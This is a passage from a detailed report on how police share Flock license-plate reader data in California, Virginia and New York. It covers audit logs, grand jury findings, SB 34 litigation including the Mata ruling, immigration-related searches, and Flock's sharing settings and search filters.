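The organization audit contains 46,371 searches by El Cajon's own officers. The network audit contains about 16.5 million rows, or more than 350 for each of those searches. Each row records a search, not a sighting of a car.

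Until March 2025, 3,000 to 3,500 agencies searched the city's data each month, most of them from other states. At the peak in summer 2024, outside agencies accounted for about 60 percent of the rows. In April 2025, the number of agencies fell from 3,469 to 558, and rows from identifiable out-of-state agencies dropped almost to zero.

The fall coincides with Flock's removal of national lookup in California, and the same drop appears in Santa Cruz's logs. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares data among police agencies around San Francisco, appears to have left the national network by May 2024, soon after the attorney general's bulletin, but El Cajon stayed until Flock removed the option. Flock's change cut off far more outside agencies than the bulletin, the letters or the lawsuit did.

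It also left less sharing for the suit to stop. The outside agencies that still have access are probably those to which El Cajon gave it one-to-one, and judging by the log, they don't seem to search its cameras very often. If few outside officers use the access, both sides' rhetoric is weaker, because the access endangers drivers less than in 2024 and a judge who ended it would also do less harm to police work.

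This evidence has a gap because the website sorted agencies by the state in their names and could not classify those without one. The unclassified agencies' share of the rows grew from about 4 percent in late 2023 to 12 percent by mid-2025. Many are probably local departments with incomplete names, but searches by a federal agency such as the Border Patrol would also be in this group.

### What the redactions hide

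El Cajon blacked out every search reason and license plate before it released the logs. In its letter, the city cited exemptions for investigative files and personal information, but did not identify the withheld fields or explain why each one qualified.

There is a good case for withholding the plates, since publishing them would reveal whom the police were interested in. That case does not extend to the reasons for the searches, because an entry such as "stolen vehicle" or "ICE" identifies nobody. Without the reasons, nobody outside the police can check the logs for immigration keywords, as researchers did with Danville's. The public cannot tell whether a Texas deputy searched El Cajon's cameras for a murderer, a man who had overstayed his visa or a woman who had had an abortion.

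The redactions also hide evidence that might help the city. If most of the outside searches concerned homicides and kidnappings, the redacted reasons would support Wells's case much better than two anecdotes do. They could also support his statement about ICE, to the extent that the entries are candid.

Case numbers are a partial substitute, useful only to someone with access to the police files. El Cajon's organization audit has none for 2023 and 2024, but about 79 percent of the searches since the start of 2025 include one.

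Attorney General Bonta can win his suit without knowing why outside officers searched El Cajon's license-plate data, but a driver seeking damages may need to know much more about what the officer was doing.

### A county grand jury checks the police

Besides the attorney general, civil grand juries can investigate local government in California. Each of the state's 58 counties has one, made up of residents. The juries cannot punish anyone, but the bodies they investigate must answer them in writing. The civil grand jury in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, published its report on plate readers on August 3, 2026, covering more than 580 cameras, nearly all of them Flock's.

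The jurors read the policies on police websites and asked every agency in the county that ran plate readers for its policy, recent audits, Flock contract and evidence of compliance. Some agencies also supplied organization audits, which the jurors read in a spreadsheet, and network audits, which could list up to 25,000 searches a month and required a database. The jurors compared the audits with the lists of agencies that had access, and interviewed police, Flock and the regional intelligence center.

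As of December 2025, the jurors found no agency in the county sharing data outside California, though Menlo Park's police had acknowledged doing so earlier. The jurors attributed most of the improvement to changes in Flock's software. Like El Cajon's logs, this suggests that the company's default settings affected compliance more than the law alone did.

The jury did find that police had shared data with the security services of two private universities, Stanford and the University of the Pacific. The police had not shown that either service was a public agency. The finding is uncertain for individual cities because the report's lists do not match. Its table shows San Bruno sharing with two such bodies and Half Moon Bay with none, yet the jury addressed the finding to Half Moon Bay and not to San Bruno.

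Sharing inside California was much wider and had few written rules. Woodside's cameras were open to three other agencies and Burlingame's to 357. Most of the policies said that an outside agency must apply in writing and sign an agreement before getting access. The jurors found no department that followed this process, and police instead approved requests in Flock's software. No policy set criteria for which California agencies should have access, although several departments had sensible informal limits, such as a 50-mile radius.

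The jurors compared 17 agencies and rated the audits of seven as strong. Four others produced no audit reports. Three policies described a system that had gone out of use years before, and five gave a retention period that differed from the one in Flock's records or the contract. Of the 14 Flock contracts the jurors saw, only Colma's required the company to follow California's rules on plate data. Leaving out such terms breaks no law, but a city that includes them could enforce them against Flock under the contract.

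### Searches on someone else's behalf

The grand jury's most important warning was about "side-sharing", its term for a California officer running a search for an agency that has no access of its own and passing on the result by phone or email. ICE obtained searches from local police in other states this way. Side-sharing would breach SB 34's limit on who can receive the data. If done for immigration enforcement, it could also breach SB 54, a 2017 law that restricts how California police can help with such enforcement.

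Limits on sharing would not prevent it, and the log would show only a California department searching California cameras. The reason entered for the search may not reveal it either. In one San Mateo department's data, 13.1 percent of the searches that California agencies ran in 2025 listed only "Investigation" as the reason. Other officers wrote "warrant", which could mean a judge's warrant for a robber or an administrative warrant from ICE.

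Case numbers help little, because California police forces have no common case system, so Burlingame cannot check a number that Fresno entered. In April 2026, Flock introduced a tool that flags unusual search patterns. It may catch an officer who runs 40 plates for ICE in a night, but it will miss one who runs a single plate as a favor, because a single search is not unusual.

The jury recommended that cities write criteria for approving, reviewing and ending access within California, carry out the audits their policies promise, and add compliance terms when they renew their contracts. It also told police to stop sharing with the private universities unless they obtain a written legal justification. City and town councils had 90 days to respond, and the sheriff had 60. They can decline a recommendation if they explain why. These modest measures would not stop a careful officer from passing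 a result to ICE unnoticed, but they would make someone in each department responsible for knowing why 300 others can search its cameras.

### Suing Flock

SB 34 also allows private lawsuits, and *Javorsky* is a class action against Flock. Flock is an attractive defendant because it operates the network for hundreds of California departments, while a suit against El Cajon can address only that city's conduct.

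A plaintiff suing Flock under SB 34 has to show that the company "knowingly caused the harm". Flock will probably answer, as it has elsewhere, that its customers chose their own settings. That answer is less convincing in California than in most states. The attorney general told police in October 2023 that the law forbade them to share data outside the state, but Flock kept offering them national lookup, a setting that allowed such sharing, until early 2025. In June 2025 Flock removed the ability to create new out-of-state connections, but it left existing ones in place and asked customers to review them. A court could find that Flock knew the setting shared data outside the state and knew that the attorney general considered this illegal.

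The plaintiffs in any such case must also prove they suffered harm. In 2026 two panels of the California Court of Appeal disagreed about what that means.

### Mata and the meaning of harm

Guillermo Mata sued Digital Recognition Network (DRN), a company whose cameras collect plate data for private investigators, mostly those who repossess cars. He hoped to represent nearly all Californians whose plates it had recorded, according to O'Neal on the legal website FindLaw. Mata alleged that DRN had tracked his plate and that its privacy policy was "lip service". But nobody had breached, misused or gained unauthorized access to his own data, according to McGuireWoods' *California Court Rules Automated License Plate Recognition Law Requires Actual Harm* (2026).

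The trial court ruled for DRN without a trial, and the Fourth District Court of Appeal agreed on July 20, 2026. Its opinion was unanimous and published (California Courts Newsroom's *Plaintiffs Must Show Actual Harm Under California's License Plate Scanner Law* (2026)), which makes it a precedent. The court held that a person can't sue if the only harm he can point to is "his own subjective belief that his privacy has been invaded" (quoted in Katten's *ALPR Update*). SB 34 allows a suit by anyone who "has been harmed by a violation", and the court reasoned that those words would be pointless if every violation counted as a harm.

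In February another panel had taken a much broader view in *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*, holding that a company harms drivers when it collects their plates without posting a privacy policy (Stiehl and Canter, 2026, *California Court of Appeal expands ALPR privacy liability*). The decision set off a wave of proposed class actions against businesses with plate readers, and Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print* describes the two rulings as a split. They can be partly reconciled, since the parking company had posted no policy and DRN had one, but they still conflict on whether a driver can be harmed when nobody has misused the data, which *Bartholomew* accepted and *Mata* rejected. Until the state Supreme Court chooses between them, trial judges can follow either.

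The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the California Supreme Court in September to take the case. They argue that SB 34 exists to protect people from mass collection of their movements, so the collection is itself a harm (King (2026), in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*). This argument is hard to square with the law, which permits the collection and regulates what happens to the data afterward. Their stronger argument is that the legislature based SB 34 on the state constitution's right to privacy. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether the court would hear the case.

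### A driver whose data left the state

*Mata* is less harmful to a driver whose data the police shared unlawfully than its headline suggests. Suppose a woman drove past one of El Cajon's cameras in January 2025. Two days later, a deputy in Florida ran her plate through national lookup for ICE, and El Cajon's system returned the sighting.

If ICE used it to arrest her, her harm is obviously more than a subjective belief. She probably has a claim even if no arrest followed. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, the law gives "unauthorized access or use" of plate data as an example of harm. According to Coblentz's *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the State's ALPR Law* (2026), the *Mata* court also relied on a legislative report that described claims by people whose information was unlawfully disclosed. Her case fits that description. El Cajon might respond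 that it had authorized the deputy's access, but a city can hardly authorize what the law forbids it to do.

Her neighbor, who drove past the same camera on the same day, has a weaker case if outside officers, such as Florida police, could have looked up his plate but didn't. Under *Mata*, his complaint resembles Mata's own, a fear of what someone might do with the data. Under *Bartholomew*, he might still argue that El Cajon's violation harmed him.

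The woman would have trouble finding out that she has a claim, because El Cajon's network audit conceals her plate. The plate should appear in the Florida agency's organization audit, but she would have to know which agency to ask, and it might refuse or black out the entry. A court could order both agencies to produce their records, but only after she had filed a suit plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

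She must also show that the defendant caused the harm knowingly, which is easier to prove against El Cajon than against most cities. El Cajon had received the attorney general's letter five months before the search, so it cannot claim that it did not know the state's position, although it can argue that it honestly disagreed. A department that had joined national lookup without understanding the setting would have a better defense.

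*Mata*'s biggest effect is on class actions. The attorney general's office found that El Cajon's cameras had detected more than 682,000 vehicles in 30 days. If each had belonged to a different driver, and each driver could claim the statutory minimum of $2,500, one month of unlawful sharing would have cost the city about $1.7 billion. Courts would be reluctant to impose that much, but the risk would worry any city attorney. But if only drivers whose records an outside officer saw can sue, the class may be small, and its lawyers must identify the members from logs in which the plates are hidden.

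The ruling does not affect Bonta's suit, because he is enforcing a public duty and is not claiming damages. Residents may be able to do the same. His brief cites decisions that let people without a special personal interest seek a writ to make a public body obey the law. An El Cajon resident could try to seek one without proving that any deputy in Florida had looked up her car. If she won, she would get an order to stop the sharing but no damages.

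## Virginia and New York: what the search logs can and cannot prove

California's attorney general can win his case against El Cajon without knowing why anyone searched the city's cameras, but in Virginia and New York the legality of a search often depends on its purpose. Journalists and civil-rights groups in both states have tried to work out that purpose from search logs, where the main evidence is a word or two that an officer typed.

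### Five Virginia counties

The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism (VCIJ), part of the public-radio station WHRO in Norfolk, received the Danville log from 404 Media and looked for Virginia agencies in it. Its reporters filtered the search reasons for terms such as "DHS", "ICE" and "CBP". In July 2025, VCIJ reported that the log showed about 50 such searches between June 2024 and April 2025 under the names of five counties, more than half of them under Fairfax County's name.

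All of these searches took place before July 1, 2025, when Virginia's act limiting the use and sharing of plate data took effect, so none could have violated it. Some may have violated the agencies' own rules. Virginia departments had listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use on their Flock transparency pages, in identical words.

VCIJ asked the five counties to explain the entries.

| County | Reasons in the log | Explanation from police or sheriff |
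|---|---|---|
| Fairfax | "DHS case assistance", among others | Not county officers; federal task-force officers may be able to search the system |
| Chesterfield | "ICE fugitive", "HSI tip for money laundering" | Immigration authorities requested three of the six searches, about a person with several convictions |
| Isle of Wight | "cbp" (five searches) | A narcotics case, worked by an investigator assigned to a CBP task force |
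| Stafford | "Assist DHS" (four searches) | A criminal case run by DHS |
| Loudoun | "HSI 03192025" | A tip about possible prostitution at a massage parlor |

Only the three Chesterfield searches have a confirmed link to a request from immigration authorities. Their purpose is still uncertain, because ICE can seek a person with convictions either to deport him, which is a civil matter, or to help prosecute him for a new crime.

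The other explanations are plausible, but police had an obvious interest in giving them, and nobody outside the departments seems to have checked them against case files. Isle of Wight's explanation is the most convincing, since drug shipments from overseas are ordinary work for CBP. Loudoun's does not explain the digits in the entry. If they are a date, they refer to March 19, 2025, six days after the search, but they may be a case number or a typing mistake.

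Fairfax matters most because of its share of the total. Captain Jesse Katzman, a police spokesman, said the county shared its system with 13 other agencies and that none of the case numbers in the entries were the county's. If he is right, the searches were logged under the wrong agency, as happened when a DEA agent used a Palos Heights detective's login. Katzman also said the system did not let Fairfax officers choose immigration enforcement as a reason, but this is weaker evidence because an officer could describe the same work in other words.

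VCIJ reported that at least five counties had shared data with federal authorities for immigration enforcement. The log supports the narrower claim that people using five counties' accounts ran searches and named immigration agencies in the reasons they entered.

### Searches of Virginia's cameras from other states

A Virginia agency would appear in Danville's log only if it had searched Danville's cameras. To find out who was searching cameras in Virginia, VCIJ requested the audit logs, from June 2024 to June 2025, of every agency in the state that used Flock. It obtained them from Bridgewater, a town with five cameras, and from rural Mecklenburg County, which listed ten. WVTF (2025) reported that Suffolk, Norfolk and Richmond, which have far larger networks, refused or did not reply, although VCIJ had filed its requests before the new act exempted such logs from disclosure.

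The two logs contained nearly 3,000 searches with the terms "ICE", "ERO", "immigration" or "deportee". VCIJ at WHRO's *Virginia surveillance network tapped thousands of times for immigration cases* (2025) attributes about nine in ten of them to agencies in other states. It also found that neither Bridgewater nor Mecklenburg County had run an immigration search itself.

This count is more reliable than the 50 from the five counties, because the list of terms left out "DHS", "HSI" and "CBP". It would therefore have included fewer drug and smuggling cases by mistake, though it would also have missed any deportation case that an officer logged under one of those names. A nationwide search leaves an entry in both logs, so the total may count some searches twice.

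Outside agencies and others had searched Bridgewater's data nearly 7 million times in a year and Mecklenburg's more than 5.3 million times. Immigration entries made up about one in 4,000 of these searches. The true share is at least that high, and possibly much higher, because the reasons most officers give don't show whether a search was related to immigration.

Within Virginia, the Warren County Sheriff's Office ran the most immigration searches. Captain Franklin Myrtle confirmed that federal immigration authorities had requested them through an analyst in the criminal investigations division who worked with federal agencies. Warren County had no 287(g) agreement. Myrtle said the searches took place "prior to July 1," so on his account they too came before the act. He added that the office no longer shared the data. His confirmation makes these the best-documented immigration searches by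 a Virginia agency.

Police in Henrico County, near Richmond, told WTVR (2025) that they had not sent plate data to federal agencies for immigration enforcement that year. That denial could be accurate and still leave open the important question of whether federal agencies had searched the county's system themselves, which police were still reviewing.

### Nine hundred searches for one car

The act required officers to record the specific purpose of each search and the type of offense under investigation. Early on the day it took effect, Norfolk police answered a 911 call about a car that had run out of fuel. The driver, who had an outstanding warrant, sped off and hit an officer, causing minor injuries. Norfolk officers then ran nearly 900 searches for the car's plate.

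VCIJ at WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (2026) draws on about 200,000 log entries by nearly 150 Virginia agencies between July and October 2025. The reasons entered for searches included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "stolen", "suspicious", "inv" and "123". Mecklenburg County had released the log even though the act exempted it from disclosure.

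The police report and the 911 call show that the officers who entered "123" were in a legitimate pursuit and didn't bother to type more. Someone who saw only the log might have thought they were trying to hide something. A count of searches can also mislead badly, since these 900 entries concern one fleeing driver.

Some vague entries have weaker explanations. A deputy in Northampton County, on Virginia's Eastern Shore, ran more than 500 searches on over 100 plates, giving the reason as "suspicious activity" or "suspicious vehicle". Sheriff David Doughty conceded that the reasons were too general but said the deputy worked on drug cases and might have been checking cars that visited a suspected dealer. His office audits its searches every month and had never referred a deputy to internal affairs over a search. Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice, which is suing Norfolk over its cameras,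 said that for many such searches "there just isn't enough information" to tell whether they complied with the law.

An entry of "123" probably proves one violation, because it records neither a purpose nor an offense, but it can't prove that the search itself was unlawful. VCIJ did not report any immigration searches among the 200,000 entries, but it could hardly have ruled them out from reasons like these.

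### The Crime Commission's surveys

The logs are much better evidence of who had access than of why they searched. VCIJ found that Virginia agencies shared data with 800 out-of-state agencies after July 1, 2025. The act bars most such sharing whatever the search was for, so an investigator doesn't need to interpret the reasons logged for searches.

The Virginia State Crime Commission, which studies criminal law and recommends legislation, reached a similar conclusion by surveying police agencies. In its January 2026 report, 20 of the 159 agencies with plate readers (13 percent, the figure Carscoops gives) said they still gave out-of-state police access. Almost a third of the state's 361 law enforcement agencies had not answered the mandatory survey. According to the Augusta Free Press, Delegate Charniele Herring, who chairs the commission and wrote the act, planned to send letters to the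 agencies that had broken the rules and those that had not replied.

Dana Schrad, who directs the state's association of police chiefs, said some departments had been unsure whether Flock had switched off the sharing for them. That is a believable excuse, but a department that doesn't know its own settings cannot reliably answer a survey about them.

Nearly every agency with plate readers answered the next survey, which the commission published in November 2026. Cline (2026) reports in *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* that the number of agencies with no policy had fallen from 26 to six, and the number keeping data for more than 21 days had fallen from 33 to seven. The commission's staff still could not determine whether agencies were complying with every part of the act. Duane Barron, a board member of the advocacy group Justice Forward, told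 the commission that dozens of agencies were breaking the law and that only two people had been charged.

State politicians wanted heavier penalties. In October, the Senate majority leader called for consequences for officers and agencies that share data illegally, according to Virginia Mercury's *Law enforcement agencies’ use of license plate reader data faces fresh scrutiny* (2026). In November, the commission recommended that officers who break the sharing rules lose their certification and that agencies pay $5,000 for each record they share improperly, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026). That fine would be hard to calculate from the audits because they list searches, not the records those searches returned.

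### Four New York departments that named ICE

On August 25, 2026, two civil-rights groups, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) and LatinoJustice PRLDEF, published *Flock Favors*, a study of immigration searches by New York police. The study draws on the logs collected by the website Have I Been Flocked?, so its evidence comes largely from other states. When a New York officer searches cameras nationwide, the search is also logged in places like Mecklenburg County. A December 2025 police bulletin traced the website's data to agencies in Washington, Colorado, California, Georgia, Illinois and Virginia. VCIJ contributed its Virginia logs, which have 12.7 million entries, according to the website's *Virginia Data Drop*.

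La Voz, a Hudson Valley magazine, quotes explicit entries from four local departments: "Immigration (civil/administrative)" in Nassau County on Long Island, "civil/administrative immigration" in Beacon, "ICE" in Glen Cove and "Wanted by ICE" in Cheektowaga, a suburb of Buffalo. *New York police agencies are searching Flock data to aid immigration enforcement* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that some of the "ICE" and "Wanted by ICE" entries date from as recently as July 2026.

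The Nassau and Beacon entries are the strongest evidence of civil immigration searches. Their wording matches the civil option in Flock's list of offense types, as does the wording of the Indiana search that reached Twin Falls. The authors describe the drivers as suspected of no crime, which is a fair reading of that label, though the officer may have known something he did not log. Entries that read "ICE" or "Wanted by ICE" show which agency the search was for, but not whether the matter was civil.

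None of the four departments appears to have answered the study publicly. The City of Beacon Police Department (2026) had already said in April that it "does not use Flock data for immigration enforcement" and that it neither shares data with ICE nor has access to ICE's data. The log entry contradicts the first part of that statement, unless the officer picked the wrong item from the menu.

Earlier in the year, Cheektowaga's town board had passed a resolution against helping with civil immigration enforcement. Town supervisor Brian Nowak said afterward, in WBEN's *Cheektowaga board passes resolution to limit CPD cooperation with ICE*, that the police worked with ICE and the Border Patrol only on criminal matters, such as when they had detained someone with a criminal record whom another agency wanted. "Wanted by ICE" could describe a case like that.

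These local searches probably broke no state law, even if all of them were for deportations. Executive Order 170 applies to state employees, not town or county police, and New York's Local Cops, Local Crimes Act took effect only on the day the study came out.

### Searches for the same plate

The study's more serious accusation is that officers hid other immigration searches behind generic reasons. It looked for these by tracing individual plates from one agency's searches to another's. Flock normally masks plates in network audits, but 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'* reports that several Flock customers made redaction errors when they released their logs, and that Have I Been Flocked? collected the results.

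On March 24, 2025, someone at the New York State Intelligence Center, where federal, state and local agencies exchange information, searched for a plate and entered "SWB 25-03-01 DHS Agent". An hour later a State Police officer searched for the same plate and entered "Investigation". The paper interprets "SWB" as the southwest border and the digits as the date of a search by a DHS employee.

The other pattern began on June 1, 2025, when a Border Patrol agent searched for a different plate. Police in Lancaster, near Buffalo, searched for it later that day and again two days later, giving the reason "inv" the second time. A week after that, an officer in neighboring Cheektowaga searched for it twice, entering "WANTED" and then "Wanted by ICE".

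The Border Patrol agent could have run that search himself, because CBP's pilot with Flock was under way at the time, according to dates Flock gave the television station News 12 (Vesey 2026, in *Eyes on the Road*). An HSI pilot was running when the Intelligence Center's search took place.

Two agencies are very unlikely to search for the same car by chance within an hour, or on the same day. The officers had probably been in contact, or were responding to the same request or alert. But the match does not show that the search was about immigration, because smuggling cases also begin at the southwest border. A federal agent who asks the State Police about a drug courier would leave the same two entries.

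Lancaster's case is stronger because the later entry in Cheektowaga shows that ICE wanted the driver, or someone connected to the car, by about June 10. The entry doesn't show why ICE wanted that person or whether the Lancaster officer knew of ICE's interest.

There is even less evidence of deliberate concealment. Norfolk's officers wrote "inv" and "123" while chasing a man who had just hit one of their colleagues, so officers give lazy reasons even when they have nothing to hide. Showing that New York officers were hiding immigration work would require evidence that the same officers gave fuller reasons for their other searches. Eleni Manis, S.T.O.P.'s research director and a co-author, told Quinlan that officers "appear to be hiding these searches", but also that she cared less about their motives than about how often police were searching for ICE. Her second point is stronger, because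 nobody can count the searches if officers don't have to document them.

The March search is the only one of these that might have broken a New York rule in force at the time, because the order covers the State Police. That possible violation depends on an inference. The local departments' entries are explicit, but they record searches that state law probably allowed.

### Why a count can be too high or too low

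Researchers who count every mention of HSI will include criminal investigations, but those who exclude them all could miss civil immigration work. The New York City Department of Investigation found that a city jail investigator assigned to an HSI task force on violent gangs had helped immigration authorities catch a man after his release, in violation of the city's sanctuary laws. An officer in the investigator's position could truthfully have entered "HSI gang task force" as a search reason while doing civil immigration work.

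Searches that returned nothing can also make a city seem more involved than it was. In Cleveland, logs showed police in Texas and Florida running immigration searches that reached the city's devices. City officials said the devices were fire and ambulance drones that could not read plates, according to a report reposted by IRTF Cleveland. They said Flock had mistakenly included the drones in its national network for a few days. If so, the searches could not have found any cars through those devices.

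The errors in the other direction are probably larger and likely to grow. In December 2025 a police intelligence center in Houston warned that Have I Been Flocked? was letting the public look up officers' searches. Houston HIDTA's *Law Enforcement Flock Information Published* (2025) advises departments to make search reasons "as vague as permissible" and gives "Investigation" as an example. It also recommends excluding from searches any agency that releases its audit logs. The center said it was concerned that suspects might learn of investigations and retaliate, which is a reasonable worry about plates and officers' names but a poor argument for hiding a general reason such as "burglary".

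If departments follow this advice, a fall in entries that mention ICE will not show that police have stopped searching on the agency's behalf. Comparisons between 2025 and later years will be especially unreliable, because officers now know that outsiders read the logs.

### The records that would settle a case

S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice want New York to require a specific reason and a case number for every search. Police in Suffolk County, on Long Island, say that they already require a case number and that their searches are subject to audits (Fuller (2026), in *Hundreds of Flock cameras on LI help solve crimes*). Virginia's experience suggests that requiring a reason achieves little unless somebody rejects entries like "123". A case number is more useful because an auditor can use it to find the file.

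An investigator looking into the State Police search of March 2025 would start with the agency's organization audit, which should identify the officer and confirm the plate. The case file, if there is one, should show what crime the officer was investigating. Emails, phone records and messages between the officer and the Intelligence Center could show whether a federal agent asked for help and what the agent said about the driver. DHS's records would show whether the agent had a criminal case or only an administrative warrant. If the officer passed on a location for civil enforcement and no law required him to, he probably broke the executive order.

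Investigators would first need login records to explain the Fairfax entries, since the police deny that their own officers ran the searches. Flock or the county could check which account and device made each search. If a federal task-force officer ran them, his agency would have the case file and Fairfax might have no record of the case.

Investigators can often skip most of this work for a search of Virginia cameras made after July 1, 2025. The network audit and the sharing settings from that date should show whether a Virginia department gave access to an out-of-state agency. Investigators would still need the case file to prove that the officer had a forbidden purpose.

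Journalists can rarely get these records, because police can usually withhold open case files and federal agencies are slow to release theirs. An official inquiry can go further. The New York City Department of Investigation examined five incidents in which New York police might have helped with civil immigration enforcement and found a violation in one (*DOI Examined Five Incidents*, 2025).

Virginia departments must delete most plate records long before the search records. An investigator who opens the case a month after a search can prove that an officer looked for a car. Even with a subpoena, though, the investigator may be unable to learn whether the search found it, unless the officer saved the result or mentioned it to someone in writing.

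## Flock's settings, filters and contract terms

A search log shows misuse only after it has happened. Starting in early 2025, Flock also changed its software to block some searches before they reached the cameras, and it later rewrote its contracts. Flock controls some of these measures and leaves others to its customers.

| Measure | From | What it checks | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from national lookup | 2025 | Whether the searching agency is in the camera's state | Flock |
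| "Federal" class of user | August 2025 | Whether a federal agency owns the account | Flock; customers still decide on one-to-one sharing |
| Search filters | June 2025 | The words in the search reason | Flock in some states, customers elsewhere |
| Offense type and case code | December 2025; end of 2026 | Whether the officer filled them in | Flock |
| Offense filtering for sharing | August 2026 | The offense type an outside officer chose | Customers |
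| Audit Assistance | April 2026 | Unusual patterns in a user's searches | Flock flags them; the user's own agency reviews them |

None of these measures affects alerts from ICE's own hotlist. Only the department can close that route, by leaving the list switched off.

### Closing three states to national lookup

In 2025 Flock stopped out-of-state agencies from using national lookup to search cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* linked the change to the site's reporting on searches for ICE and to Virginia's new act. The restriction depended only on the locations of the camera and the searching agency, not on the purpose of the search.

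This worked, at least in California. The number of agencies searching El Cajon's cameras fell by more than 80% in a month, according to the city's logs. There is no equally good outside evidence that Flock's other measures work.

But one-to-one sharing remained available, and departments in Illinois and Virginia kept sharing with hundreds of agencies outside their states. Flock went further in California, where it blocked new connections with out-of-state agencies in June 2025 and removed existing ones if the customer agreed. El Cajon kept its connections. The change also doesn't affect a California officer who runs a plate for ICE, because the search comes from inside the state.

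Flock calls sharing a local decision, but it switched off national lookup for every California department at once. Although Flock could say it was only following state law, the company clearly can limit sharing for a whole state when it wants to.

### Mountain View

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, wanted tighter limits than California law required. Its policy required even California agencies to get the city police department's approval before searching its cameras. By January 2026 the department's online dashboard listed about 75 approved agencies.

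That month the police disclosed that the limits had failed twice. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that a "nationwide" search setting was on from August to November 2024, when the city had only one camera. The federal agencies that got access included offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, two Air Force bases and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada, none of which is an immigration agency. The city said Flock had turned on the setting without the police department's permission or knowledge.

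The second failure exposed far more data. Statewide lookup was on for 29 of the 30 cameras until January 5, 2026, almost 17 months after the first camera went live. The Mountain View Voice (2026), a local newspaper, found that more than 250 agencies without approval ran roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025. These were California agencies, so SB 34 probably allowed the sharing, but the city's policy did not.

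No one can now find out what the federal agencies saw because, according to the city, Flock kept no records from the period that would show whether it had returned any plate data. The police also blacked out the search reasons before giving the logs to the newspaper.

On February 2 the police turned off all 30 cameras. The chief, Mike Canfield, told residents that he had lost confidence in Flock, according to The Record's *California city turns off Flock cameras after company shared data without authorization*. The city later ended the partnership, according to KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*.

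The next day Flock sent its California customers a letter in which Colwell called it a "bedrock principle" that customers "own and control" their data, and said every agency could see its sharing settings at all times. He acknowledged that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities and that clearer guidance would have helped them. He dated the end of national lookup to March 2025, the block on new out-of-state connections to June, the search filters to July and the list of offense types to December. He did not mention Mountain View or explain who had switched on its national setting.

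If the settings were visible, Mountain View's police could have noticed the statewide setting at any time over 17 months. The network audit would also have listed hundreds of agencies they had never approved. Canfield admitted to the Mountain View Voice that his department's audits had focused on its own officers. The department looked further partly because the newspaper had requested the records the previous July.

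The police therefore share the blame, but failing to notice a setting is different from choosing it. The city says it worked with Flock at the outset to design a system that prohibited out-of-state sharing. Flock's spokespeople responded to the accusation by saying they would take up the concerns with the city. Colwell's letter also includes an assurance that out-of-state sharing in California now "cannot be enabled by Flock". There would be little reason to promise this if Flock had never been able to enable it. A record of which account changed the setting would resolve the dispute, but neither side appears to have published one.

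Fortune (2026) reported a case like Mountain View's in Oxnard, northwest of Los Angeles, where an audit found that Flock had enabled a "nationwide query" although the city's setting was "California only". If that is right, an administrator who checked the settings page would have seen nothing wrong, and Colwell's assurance about visibility would be much weaker.

Mountain View's larger problem was statewide lookup, which Flock's dated improvements would not have fixed either. They dealt with agencies outside California and with the reasons for searches, and statewide lookup stayed on for ten months after the first improvement.

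### A separate class for federal agencies

When Flock paused its federal pilots in August 2025, Langley promised to put all federal customers in a separate "Federal" category. The label would appear on sharing requests and in audits, and federal users would no longer take part in statewide or nationwide lookup.

Excluding federal agencies from lookup matters more than labeling them. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights documented a sharing report from police in Arlington, Washington, dated July 29, 2025, that already listed "US Border Patrol [Federal]". That was almost four weeks before Langley's announcement, and Arlington shared data despite the label. Exclusion from lookup would have closed the route the Border Patrol probably used to reach Renton and nine other Washington departments that had not authorized it by name.

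The category depends on who owns the account, so it doesn't show when a federal agent is using a local one. The Institute for Justice objected within days that federal agents "can just ask other Flock customers to run searches or share log-in information". Flock has responded to such criticism by saying that its product blocks immigration searches where the law forbids cooperation, and that customers decide for themselves everywhere else. But the blocking relies on search filters, which work only if the officer gives the real reason for the search.

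Flock's response to the problem of borrowed logins is stronger. In August 2026 it made multi-factor authentication mandatory, so a password alone no longer opens an account. An officer could still give a federal agent the second code, but running searches without the officer's knowledge, as happened to the detective in Palos Heights, would be harder.

Local police with powers delegated by ICE fall outside the federal category too. Columbus, Ohio, had stopped sharing nationwide but still belonged to a statewide network that included at least one sheriff's office with a 287(g) agreement. A police audit in July 2026 found that up to 15,577 searches of the city's cameras might have been related to immigration, according to WYSU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026). The department had already asked Flock for a way to exclude 287(g) agencies. It had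 also said that it couldn't see which agencies could search its cameras. That is hard to reconcile with Colwell's assurance that every agency can always see this.

Columbus's mayor ended statewide sharing. A category for agencies with 287(g) agreements would have let the city exclude them and keep sharing with its other Ohio partners. Flock could build that category from the list of agencies that have signed, without judging any officer's motives.

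### Filters that read the search reason

When an officer searches the cameras of many agencies, a filter checks the stated reason for terms associated with immigration enforcement or reproductive care. If it finds one, the search leaves out every network that has the filter on, according to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025). An Indiana officer who gives a civil immigration reason should get no results from Illinois, but can still search cameras in Idaho.

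Flock turns the filters on automatically where it believes state law requires them. Flock Safety's *Flock Aligns License Plate Reader Technology with State-Specific Legal Frameworks* (2026) lists eight states with both filters: California, Colorado, Illinois, New Jersey, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Washington. Eight others, including New York and Connecticut, had only the reproductive-care filter in February 2026, as did Washington, D.C. Since November 2025, administrators elsewhere have been able to turn on the filters themselves.

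The list reflects Flock's reading of each state's law, and sometimes outside pressure. Oregon's filters date from July 25, 2025, after Senator Ron Wyden asked for them. State officials had just confirmed to him that Oregon had no statewide policy on plate readers, according to his office's *Wyden Announces Agreement by License Plate Surveillance Tech Company* (2025). At first the filters did not affect searches by Oregon's own police. Flock's February 2026 description of the filters also covers an agency's own searches, so a local officer in a filtered state who types "ICE" should now get no results.

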